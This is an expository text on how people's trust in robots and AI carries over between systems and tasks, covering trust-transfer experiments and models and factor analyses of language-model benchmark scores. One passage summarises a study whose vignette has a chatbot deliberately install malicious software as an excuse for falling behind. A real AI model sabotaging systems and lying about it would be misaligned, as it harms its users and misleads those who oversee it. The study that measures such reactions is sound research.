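In most of these experiments, people judged parts of one system. Distrust can also spread between separate systems that do the same job.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this question, with 3,724 people in total. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, employed by Kentucky would be to make similar mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, on a scale from 1 to 7. A similar gap appeared among 202 people with a background in technology who read about wrongful accusations of fraud.

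Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than human workers. When they told participants that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common, the ratings were almost the same, at 4.64 for an algorithm and 4.45 for a person. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. The effect may discourage people from using public services. In another study, parents and pregnant women read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, and then said how willing they were to apply for family benefits that the same kind of decision-maker would calculate. Those in the algorithm group were less willing to apply.

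All the participants in these comparisons read about a failure. People then expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but the results don't show how much of that expectation came from the failure, because some people may have expected more mistakes from algorithms all along. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in some studies by telling everyone how often such calculations go wrong.

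Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between AI and human errors in the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They attribute it to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. This explanation is compatible with the idea that people see AI systems as alike, but it would call for a different remedy. An AI company could reassure the public by showing that its system learns from errors, as well as by explaining how it differs from other systems.

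One assistant's immoral act can also lead people to expect immoral behavior from similar assistants. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and in the other it followed standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely that kind of assistant was, in general, to act immorally. Average ratings were higher among those who read the malicious version, at 3.93 versus 2.74 out of 7 for chatbots and 3.49 versus 2.67 for human assistants. The increase for chatbots was not statistically significantly different from the increase for human assistants.

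In a second study, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. An AI's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs in general, but a human's misconduct did not affect their view of humanity. This may be partly because people have met thousands of humans, so they learn little from one more bad one. The researchers measured moral judgements, not trust or reliance, but people who think a system is likely to cheat have a reason not to rely on it.

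Everett and colleagues conclude from a wider review that trust in AI depends on the particular agent and varies from person to person. The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can trust one AI system much more than another and still lower their trust in both when a third one fails.

People can also pick up distrust from each other. In an experiment with 40 participants, Duan et al. paired teams of two humans and an AI for simulated reconnaissance with remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI by working with it, but between teams they were more vulnerable to negative word of mouth. The sample is small for questions about whole teams, since teammates influence one another and aren't independent cases. Still, the result suggests that a crew may trust its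 robot less because of a failure that none of its members saw, at a task their robot doesn't do.

### When spreading is a mistake

In the gauge experiments, the researchers set the other aids never to fail, so any loss of trust in them was undeserved. Participants didn't know this at the start. Suppose a participant sees one aid fail and thinks there is a 20% chance that a second aid has the same fault. If she believes the fault would make the second aid 70% reliable and that otherwise it is perfect, she should expect it to be right 94% of the time (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70%). If it gets the next five cases right, the chance that it shares the fault falls to about 4%, and after ten correct cases it is below 1%.

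Some loss of trust is therefore reasonable at first, but it should fade as the good aids continue to work well. Participants who received feedback and still rated perfect components lower, as some did with the gauges and the drones, were probably making a mistake. Participants who imagined being passengers on a flight are harder to fault, because they had no chance to see the flaps work, and masks that drop by accident might be a sign of poor maintenance throughout the aircraft.

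It can also be right to stop using a component without distrusting it. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if all its subsystems work. When one becomes unreliable, the operator should perhaps shut down the others too, however well they are working. Walliser and colleagues' participants had no such reason to doubt the three accurate drones, and the extra checking took up their time.

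When an AI agent uses one model for several jobs, a failure at one job is a reason to lose some trust in the others. The separate components studied in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to such agents. Muir and Moray's operators responded in much this way. Their distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, where a shared fault was plausible, but not to an independent component.

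Users of AI agents often can't see where one component ends and another begins. Lopez and colleagues changed people's trust by giving the rooms separate voices, without changing how reliable the automation was. If a company gave four names and voices to a single model, users might judge each assistant by its own record and miss a weakness that all four shared. An agent with one name might also use separate programs for arithmetic and writing, in which case a fault in its arithmetic would be a poor reason to distrust its writing.

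Separate AI systems may also share weaknesses. Longoni and colleagues think it unlikely that different government agencies use similar algorithms, because the agencies build their own or hire different contractors. But *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, an essay on errors in AI, describes a comparison of more than 350 AI models in which models that failed gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The best models were the most likely to agree on wrong answers. This agreement doesn't show how much one model's failure raises the chance that another will fail, but it suggests that people have some reason to treat such models as alike.

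The components in the gauge and drone experiments never shared a fault, so those experiments can't show whether people spread distrust more when components do share one. A more informative experiment would give some components a common fault and leave others independent, tell participants which were connected, and measure whether distrust spread mainly between the connected ones.

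## How trust carries over from one task to another

*Trust transfer* is a change in trust for one task caused by seeing the machine perform another. For example, a crew that has watched its robot carry a plank will probably form an opinion about whether it could carry a door, and perhaps about whether it could find its way out of the building. In the gauge and drone studies, researchers tested whether distrust spreads between separate components. Transfer studies keep the machine the same and change the task, so they test more directly how task-specific people's trust is. If trust transferred completely, each person would have a single level of trust in each machine, and if it never transferred, people would learn nothing about a new task from watching the machine do others.

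### A robot in a flat and a car in a headset

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment run in two settings with 32 people, recruited on a university campus and 24 years old on average. In the household setting, a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, worked in a laboratory arranged like a studio flat. Six of its 12 possible tasks involved picking up and placing objects, such as a soda bottle, a glass cup or a lemon, and six involved moving around the room, for instance to the door or behind a walking person. In the driving setting, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car. The car also had 12 possible tasks, six in parking and six in manoeuvres such as merging lanes or crossing a roundabout.

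Participants first sorted the 12 tasks into four equal groups by category and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks. Next they watched it attempt two tasks from one group, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. Finally they rated the same three tasks again. One of the three came from the same group as the demonstrations, one had the same category but a different difficulty, and one had the same difficulty but a different category. The researchers kept the failures mild, such as the arm missing its object or the robot driving to the wrong place, because a disaster might have destroyed all trust in the robot.

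After the household demonstrations, people's trust in another task differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by an average of 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points if they were in different ones. The pattern was the same for driving. The demonstrations also changed people's trust ratings more for tasks in the same category than for tasks in the other one. One participant who had watched the robot handle a soda bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the two have similar shapes.

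Ratings for the other category changed too, by a smaller but statistically significant amount. This is the study's main evidence that some trust is general, but it is weaker than it looks because Soh and colleagues measure the size of a change in trust and ignore its direction. If a person rates a task 4 and a few minutes later rates it 5 for no particular reason, that adds to the average change, and so does a move from 5 to 4. The average would therefore be above zero even if the demonstrations had no effect on unrelated tasks. The finding that trust changed more for similar tasks doesn't have this problem, since such re-rating should affect both kinds of task about equally.

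Participants also completed Muir's questionnaire, which measures trust in the machine as a whole. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other category. The squared correlations show that the two ratings share 86% to 88% of their variation for the similar tasks and 25% to 36% for the different ones. People who have just watched a robot pick up a bottle seem to answer general questions about it largely by thinking about how it picks things up. A general questionnaire may therefore measure something narrower than overall trust, and its scores could change if the researcher chose another demonstration.

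The experiment has limits. Participants sorted the tasks by category just before rating them, which probably encouraged them to think in categories. They saw only two demonstrations and had nothing to lose if the robot failed. The researchers programmed every success and failure in advance, so the experiment measured how much trust transferred but couldn't test whether that amount was right.

### Trust as a function over tasks

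To predict such ratings, Soh and colleagues describe trust as a function that takes a task and returns the probability a person gives to the robot succeeding at it. Each probability depends on a hidden score, which is higher for tasks the person thinks the robot is good at. Before seeing the robot work, the person is uncertain about all these scores. The model represents this uncertainty with a *Gaussian process*, in which the scores for any set of tasks follow a joint normal distribution and some scores tend to rise and fall together.

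How strongly two scores move together depends on a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two tasks:

similarity(x, x′) = exp(−d²),

where d is the distance between tasks x and x′ on a map of tasks that the model learns. Identical tasks have a similarity of 1, and tasks far apart on the map have a similarity close to 0. When the robot succeeds or fails, the model revises the person's beliefs about every score by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. It then converts the scores back into trust:

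trust = Φ(mean score / √(variance of score + noise)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The noise term accounts for luck, since even a good robot sometimes fails.

Suppose that every score starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the noise variance is also 1. Trust is then 0.50 for every task at the start. After a single success, trust in a task with similarity s to the one demonstrated is

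trust = 1/2 + arcsin(s/2)/π.

| Task | Similarity to the demonstrated task | Before | After one success | After two successes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| A similar task | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.649 | 0.723 | 0.351 |
| A different task | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.468 |

Trust in the similar task rises almost as much as trust in the demonstrated one, while trust in the different task hardly changes. Trust would be strictly task-specific if the similarity between any two tasks were set to 0, so that a success at one left the others at 0.50, and completely general if it were set to 1, which would give the whole machine a single trust value. Partial pooling falls between these extremes, but it treats all the other tasks as equally relevant, whereas this model gives more weight to those most like the task being judged.

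### Success at hard and easy tasks

A driver who can reverse into a tight space between parked cars can presumably drive forwards into an empty one, but the opposite inference is much riskier. Soh and colleagues found that people reason about robots in the same way. After successful driving demonstrations, trust in an easier task differed by an average of 1.25 points from trust in the task people had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. The article's text reports the same pattern for household tasks, but the order in which it prints the two household averages contradicts this, so the driving figures are safer to quote. After failures, distrust seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. One participant argued that a robot that had failed to get around a stationary object could hardly follow a moving one.

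The model in the table can't reproduce this asymmetry. The similarity between a lemon and a bottle is the same in both directions, so trust transfers equally well either way, and a failure lowers trust by exactly as much as a success raises it. The model needs a prior that depends on difficulty, which Soh and colleagues tried adding in two ways. They either gave hard tasks a lower average score from the start or gave the model a few imaginary past successes and failures, chosen to fit the data, to represent a typical person's earlier experience.

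A small change to the example shows the effect. Suppose an easy task starts with a mean score of 1, a hard task starts with −1, and their similarity is 0.9.

| Evidence | Trust in the easy task | Trust in the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Success at the hard task | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Success at the easy task | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Failure at the easy task | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Failure at the hard task | 0.71 | 0.17 |

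Success at the hard task raises trust in the machine's ability to do the easy one by 16 points out of 100, while success at the easy task raises trust in its ability to do the hard one by only 5. Success at a hard task is surprising, and under Bayes' rule, surprising evidence changes beliefs more. For the same reason, failure at the easy task lowers trust in the machine's ability to do the hard one from 0.24 to 0.08.

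The example also shows a weakness in how the experiment measured the asymmetry. Before the robot has done anything, trust in it differs by 52 points between the two tasks. After a success, the gap is 45 points if the robot did the hard task and 54 if it did the easy one, a difference that comes partly from the starting levels of trust. Soh and colleagues compared such gaps after the demonstrations, so some of the 2.43 points may have existed beforehand. Comparing how much each rating changed would give better evidence of transfer.

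### Predicting people's ratings

The article presents two other models besides the Gaussian process. One is a neural network that stores a summary of everything the person has seen the robot do and combines it with a description of the new task. It makes few assumptions about how people reason. The other is a hybrid that adds a correction learned from the data to the Bayesian update.

Soh and colleagues compared these with two simpler models that ignore the task. In one, trust is a single number that rises after successes and falls after failures, much as in an earlier model called OPTIMo. In the other, trust never changes. They tested all the models on held-out participants, and then on held-out tasks. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

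| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian process without it | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single number | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
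| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid has the lowest error in every column. Its error is 13% to 17% lower than the single-number model's for new people and 20% to 27% lower for new tasks, where knowing which tasks are alike should help most. For new people in the driving setting, the Gaussian process without imaginary experience did no better than the single-number model, so task similarity helped there only when the model also accounted for people's initial expectations.

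Representing trust as a single general number works fairly well. Compared with constant trust, it achieves between half and three-quarters of the hybrid's reduction in error. The hybrid's remaining advantage is modest, about a seventh of a point on the original seven-point scale for new people in the household setting and a third of a point for new tasks in driving. But the experiment favored the single number, because two of the three tasks each person rated belonged to the same category as the demonstrations. The single number would probably do worse for a machine with a wider range of jobs.

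The models can also make odd predictions because they measure how similar tasks are by the words in their descriptions. They use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are alike for words that appear in similar contexts. After the robot had succeeded at navigating around obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one model predicted trust of 0.86 for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana. Those predictions are sensible, but it also predicted 0.83 for navigating to the moon. Predictions from a model that learns only from wording may not reflect people's knowledge that some tasks are physically impossible.

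People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. In the hybrid model, the learned correction was sometimes large even when the Bayesian update was close to zero. But predictions got worse when the researchers removed the Bayesian part, so the rule seems to be a useful approximation.

### Matching capabilities to requirements

Two tasks can be worded similarly and still demand very different levels of skill. Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, therefore rate each task from 0 to 1 on how much it requires of several capabilities, and each machine from 0 to 1 on how much of each capability it has. The model is "bi-directional" because it can predict a person's trust in a robot or calculate how far a robot should trust a person. It is one of many such models; Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026),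 in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, found 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed a mathematical model of trust for robots and tested it in an experiment.

In the model, an observer believes that a capability lies somewhere between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u, with every value in between equally likely. If a task requires level r, the chance that the machine has enough of that capability is

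The value is 1 if r is at or below ℓ, (u − r)/(u − ℓ) if r lies between the limits, and 0 if r is at or above u.

Trust in the task is the product of these chances over all the capabilities. The model uses sharp limits for a robot's judgements and smooth curves for people's.

Suppose a rescue crew applies the robot's version to a job that requires 0.5 of grip and 0.7 of vision. The crew knows nothing about its robot, so both capabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and trust is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The robot then succeeds at another job that requires 0.6 of grip and 0.4 of vision, and these figures become the new lower limits of its capabilities. Its grip is now certainly sufficient for the first job, and the chance that its vision is sufficient is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so trust rises to 0.50. This version produces the asymmetry between hard and easy tasks without a special prior, because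 a robot that succeeds at a demanding task must be capable of any task that requires less of each capability.

Failures are harder to interpret. If the robot next fails at a job requiring 0.9 of grip and 0.8 of vision, the model lowers both upper limits to those figures. The chance that its vision is good enough for the original job falls to (0.8 − 0.7)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25, and so does trust in that job. The update rule uses only the fact that the robot failed, but people can often see why. A crew member who saw that the robot failed only because its grip slipped would have no reason to doubt its vision and should keep trust at 0.50.

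Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model with 284 online workers, who rated how much sensing and computing power an automated car needs for each of four driving tasks. The workers also watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated their trust in the car to do the fourth. The model's average error was 0.196, compared with 0.220 for Soh and colleagues' Gaussian process and 0.280 for a single-number model like OPTIMo.

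Part of this advantage may come from better information. The capability model received each worker's own ratings of the tasks, while the Gaussian process had only the wording of the task descriptions. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that needing these ratings is a drawback. They also didn't test the hybrid model, which had usually made better predictions than the plain Gaussian process. The capability model's much larger advantage over the single-number model supports the broader conclusion that people take the task into account.

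This way of describing trust partly agrees with both the task-specific and the general view. People still trust a machine for a particular task, but that trust comes from beliefs about a few capabilities that many tasks share. This is a numerical form of the capability matching that defenders of the task-specific view use when a machine has no record. *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) discusses how a team could use it to divide work between people and robots.

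### Capability and intention

A passenger may be sure that a self-driving car can handle heavy traffic but worry that it will take risks to arrive sooner. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested how such worries affect delegation. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone. On each turn the drone could fly to one of two sites, and the player either let it choose or gave up points to take control and choose the site. Players first played five turns of a search task and saw the result of each. They then played three turns of a mapping task and three of a fire-fighting task without seeing any results, so they had to rely on what they had learned from the search.

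The researchers varied the drone's capability and intention separately. A capable drone succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. "Intention" meant how much risk the drone took. Cautious drones favoured sites where success was likely, and bold ones accepted a higher chance of failure to find more targets. Half of the players believed that another person was choosing the sites, although software always made the choice.

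Players noticed the drones' differences in capability and risk-taking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones 0.52 for capability and the less capable ones 0.29, and they rated the bold drones 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones 0.42.

Players' beliefs about their partner's capability and intention carried over to new tasks separately. Mapping needed the same skill as searching, taking photographs in various kinds of weather, but the choice was between wide coverage and accuracy, with no difference in risk. Fire-fighting needed a new skill but involved the same choice between safety and reward as searching. Among players who knew they had a robot partner, capability ratings moved by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Intention ratings moved by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. Capability ratings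 therefore changed less when the new task needed the same skill, and intention ratings changed less when it involved the same kind of choice. Ratings of overall trust did not differ significantly between the two tasks, so asking only about overall trust would have missed this pattern.

The difference is small for capability, however. Players' opinion of the drone's photography carried over to fire-fighting almost as well as to mapping, although dropping water on a fire has little to do with taking pictures. Players may have judged the drone's capability partly as a general quality.

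Overall trust was not enough to predict which turns players would leave to the drone. Xie and colleagues compared several statistical models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra variables. Lower values are better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence. A model that included capability, intention, the player's own preference and whatever else was in their overall trust had an AIC 82 lower than one based on overall trust alone. Leaving out intention raised the full model's AIC by 84, and leaving out capability raised it by 39.

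Players wanted a drone that could do the job and would make the choices they would have made. By the researchers' estimates, raising a drone's risk-taking rating from 0.42 to 0.66 lowers the odds that a cautious player will delegate to it by about 35%, but raises the odds for a player who likes risk by about 69%. Raising its capability rating from 0.29 to 0.52 increases the odds by about 24% for both kinds of player.

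This is a problem for the task-specific view too, because the players' overall rating measured how far they trusted the drone "to perform the task autonomously" rather than general trust in the strict sense. Naming a task therefore doesn't make trust a good guide to reliance if the rating leaves out what the machine is trying to achieve. Drones with the same success rate can also differ in ability. Suppose a clear site has two targets and a stormy site has five. A capable, bold drone flies into the storm and succeeds 66% of the time, while a less capable, cautious drone flies to the clear site and succeeds equally often. If the next mission has only clear weather, the capable drone will succeed every time and the other will still fail on about a third of its flights.

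Some players overestimated a less capable, cautious drone because it avoided difficult sites. Of those who had this drone, 22.5% described it as highly capable and cautious when they thought they were working with a robot, and 52.5% did so when they thought a person was choosing.

People who base trust on competence can reply that choosing well is part of the task. If success means finding targets at a risk the crew accepts, a reckless drone has a poor record. This reply works when all the drone's users want the same thing. When they don't, the drone needs a separate record for each user, and a cautious commander can learn little from a bold commander's record. Users then have to decide what counts as success, a choice the ecological view emphasises, before they can calculate how often the machine succeeds.

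Trust and reliance also differed in the game. Players who thought their partner was a person reported more trust and believed the partner's aims were closer to their own, but they didn't delegate significantly more often.

Designers can also have the robot help its partner form accurate beliefs. In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), a robot helps a person collect items on a shopping list that only the person knows, and neither can pick up every item. A robot that ignored the person's limits might conclude that she doesn't want an item when in fact she can't lift it. The researchers' planning method keeps estimates of what the person wants, what she can do and what she thinks the robot can do. It also rewards the robot for correcting her beliefs, even by deliberately showing her that it can't perform an action. In an experiment with 28 people, the method earned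 higher scores than one without these estimates, and there were signs that people trusted the robot more.

### Competence and delegation in newer experiments

An unpleasant manner seems to matter much less than a bad intention. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025), in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, analysed the responses of 373 Italians who directed NAO, a small humanoid robot, through a website. They told it which blocks to move and watched videos of it building a tower. The robot either completed the tower or failed. It was either cheerful and encouraging or grumpy and reluctant, and it either did only what people asked or also moved the next block. Afterwards, people said how much of a new tower they would leave to it.

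Competence had the largest effect. People rated their confidence in the robot's abilities at 4.61 out of 6 when it had succeeded and 2.96 when it had failed. The scores for delegating the new tower were 3.91 and 2.64 out of 5, with higher scores meaning more delegation. People felt warmer toward the cheerful robot than the grumpy one (4.01 versus 2.95), but the robot's personality had no significant overall effect on delegation. Warm feelings did not predict delegation either, once the researchers controlled for confidence in the robot's abilities.

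These results fit with the drone game. The grumpy robot complained but still pursued the person's goal, and people were told in the question about the new tower that the robot understood that goal. They had little doubt about what the robot was trying to do, so they could concentrate on whether it could do it.

The effect of initiative on delegation depended on competence for the cheerful robot. When that robot was competent, people delegated more to the version that moved extra blocks on its own than to the version that only followed instructions (4.15 versus 3.27). When it was incompetent, they delegated more to the version that only followed instructions (3.03 versus 2.16). Initiative made no significant difference for the grumpy robot, although people still delegated considerably more to it when it was competent.

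This is an easy test of transfer, because a second tower is nearly the same task as the first. It shows that people extend trust to a close variant, which even someone who thinks trust is strictly task-specific would probably accept. Competence and the other factors together explained only 18% of the variation in delegation.

Experiments in which the tasks differ more would be more informative, and some researchers have begun to run them. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people take turns with a robot to search for symbols on cubes, and then solve reasoning problems for which the robot recommends answers. They get no feedback on the reasoning problems, so if they follow the robot's advice, it isn't because feedback has shown its answers to be correct. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot succeeds, fails and apologises in one task,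 and then does the same in another. The study uses two tasks because testing only one can make trust look higher or lower than it would be in other tasks.

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) poses the greatest difficulty for predicting transfer. In three experiments, people saw a robot perform a task in one environment and predicted how it would do at a related or unrelated task in another. Their judgements of what the robot could do varied so much that the experiments showed no systematic transfer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Soh and colleagues, who kept the robot in one setting and had participants sort the tasks themselves before rating them. An average can also hide transfer if the same demonstration raises some people's trust and lowers other people's, just as it can hide the spread of distrust between agents.

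## Whether a machine's competence is general, and whether people judge it correctly

The experiments with scripted robots couldn't show whether people's expectations about new tasks were right. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents, allow a better test. Companies have released hundreds of them, and many of these models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so researchers can measure how well a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another, and whether people predict the second score correctly.

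### How factor analysis works

The usual way to test whether competence is general is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to AI by treating tasks as test questions and models as test-takers. This analogy is only mathematical and doesn't imply that models think as people do.

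A researcher starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. She rescales each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Each entry then shows how far a model stands above or below the other models on that benchmark. In the simplest version of factor analysis, each entry has two parts:

score = loading × g + remainder.

Here *g* is the model's general ability, and the loading is how closely scores on the benchmark follow it. The remainder is what is specific to that model on that benchmark, including luck. The squared loading is the share of the variation in scores that general ability explains, and the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Scores on two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72.

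*AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this model with its opposite, in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and all the correlations between benchmarks are zero. An AI system's score in mathematics would then not help predict how well it follows instructions. Someone who refuses to count evidence from other tasks is in effect assuming that this second model is true.

### What it finds across language models

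On the benchmarks researchers have examined, language models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of 29 models and 27 tasks, found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Burnell and colleagues concluded that models have three abilities, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the abilities were not independent.

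*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. A single factor did not fit the data well, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Many public models are adaptations of a few others, so the 591 models probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

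A correlation of 0.73 is high, but a model's score on one test still predicts its score on another only roughly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best guess for a model one standard deviation above average on one test is that it will be 0.73 standard deviations above average on another. About 95% of such models will fall between 0.6 standard deviations below average and 2.1 above.

Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied principal component analysis, a closely related method, to the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, and found that three components captured about 97% of the variation. As *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, a model's position on such components also helps predict its performance as an agent, so this general ability extends beyond exam questions.

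Newer studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examines 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same figure for eight tests in Danish. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, though only 19 models were tested on all five.

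The last of these studies also found an exception. Scores on HumanEval, a test of writing code, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. If reliable, this would mean that a model's general knowledge barely predicts how well it writes code. But some pairs of benchmarks in the study had only five models in common. With five models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.87 to 0.89, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

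A large general factor could also partly reflect which tests people choose. The neuropsychological study takes its 75% figure as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and proposes adding tests of more basic mental operations to broaden the range. If testers seldom measure negotiation or tact, factor analysis can't show whether a model that is good at mathematics is also good at those.

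Some researchers go further and give each model a single number. *One Capability or Many?* describes a 2025 project that placed 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. The Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI, a research group, uses this approach. It estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, together with a slope a that shows how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. The expected score is

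expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and the slope is 1. It should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. A single general ability thus predicts very different scores on the two benchmarks.

### A ranking is not a profile

Factor analysis is about which models tend to do better than others, but someone who works with one model usually wants to know which jobs it does well.

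| Model | Summarising reports | Checking accounts | Planning journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 30% |

The models rank in the same order on every task, all the correlations are 1, and a general factor explains 100% of the variation. Yet each model scores 60 points higher on summarising than on planning. The analysis doesn't show this gap because rescaling each column removes its average, which removes the differences in difficulty between tasks.

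Partial pooling depends on how much one machine's success rate varies between tasks, and factor analysis discards that variation. Therefore, even if one factor explains 75% or 90% of the differences between models, that is no reason to assume that any single model is similarly good at everything.

General ability is still useful, provided the user also knows how hard the task is for machines. Suppose nobody has tried model B on planning journeys. B falls halfway between A and C on the other two tasks, and A and C score 10% and 30% on planning, so 20% is a sensible estimate for B. Its 70% average on the other two tasks would be a terrible one. This version of the general view is consistent with the example, but it requires other machines' results on the same task, which may not exist for an unusual job.

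The general factor also matters less when all the candidates are good. Suppose general ability varies among all models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each model's particular strengths and weaknesses add independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test. The correlation between two tests is then 15²/(15² + 5²) = 0.90. Among the best few models, general ability might vary by only 4 points, and the correlation falls to 4²/(4² + 5²) = 0.39. Most studies include weak models as well as strong ones. Their correlations are a good guide for choosing between an old, small model and a new, large one, but they overstate how well one test predicts another among this year's leaders.

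### How uneven the best models are

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the results are below.

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (partial credit) | Using a computer | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
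| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Expert questions | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Chartography | Reading charts | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| RoboDojo Sim | Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

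Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on all seven tests, as a general factor would predict. Opus 5.5 is 10 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on expert questions but about 9 points behind on scientific research, so neither is better at everything. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, with a score of 53.9%.

Fable 5.2's advantage varies just as much. It beats Opus 5.5 by 2 points at using a computer and by 25 at controlling a robot. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it does worse on some other tests, such as ProgramBench, where it scored 85.6% compared with 91.2% for Opus 5.5. He also still prefers the older model for editing. A firm that replaced Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 everywhere would gain overall but might do one or two jobs worse.

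Companies choose which results to publish, so the table probably favours Fable 5.2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work and passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate. Both companies could be right, because they tested different things.

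Models also perform unevenly on tests designed to measure separate mental functions. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports marked differences between functions within every model and between models on each function.

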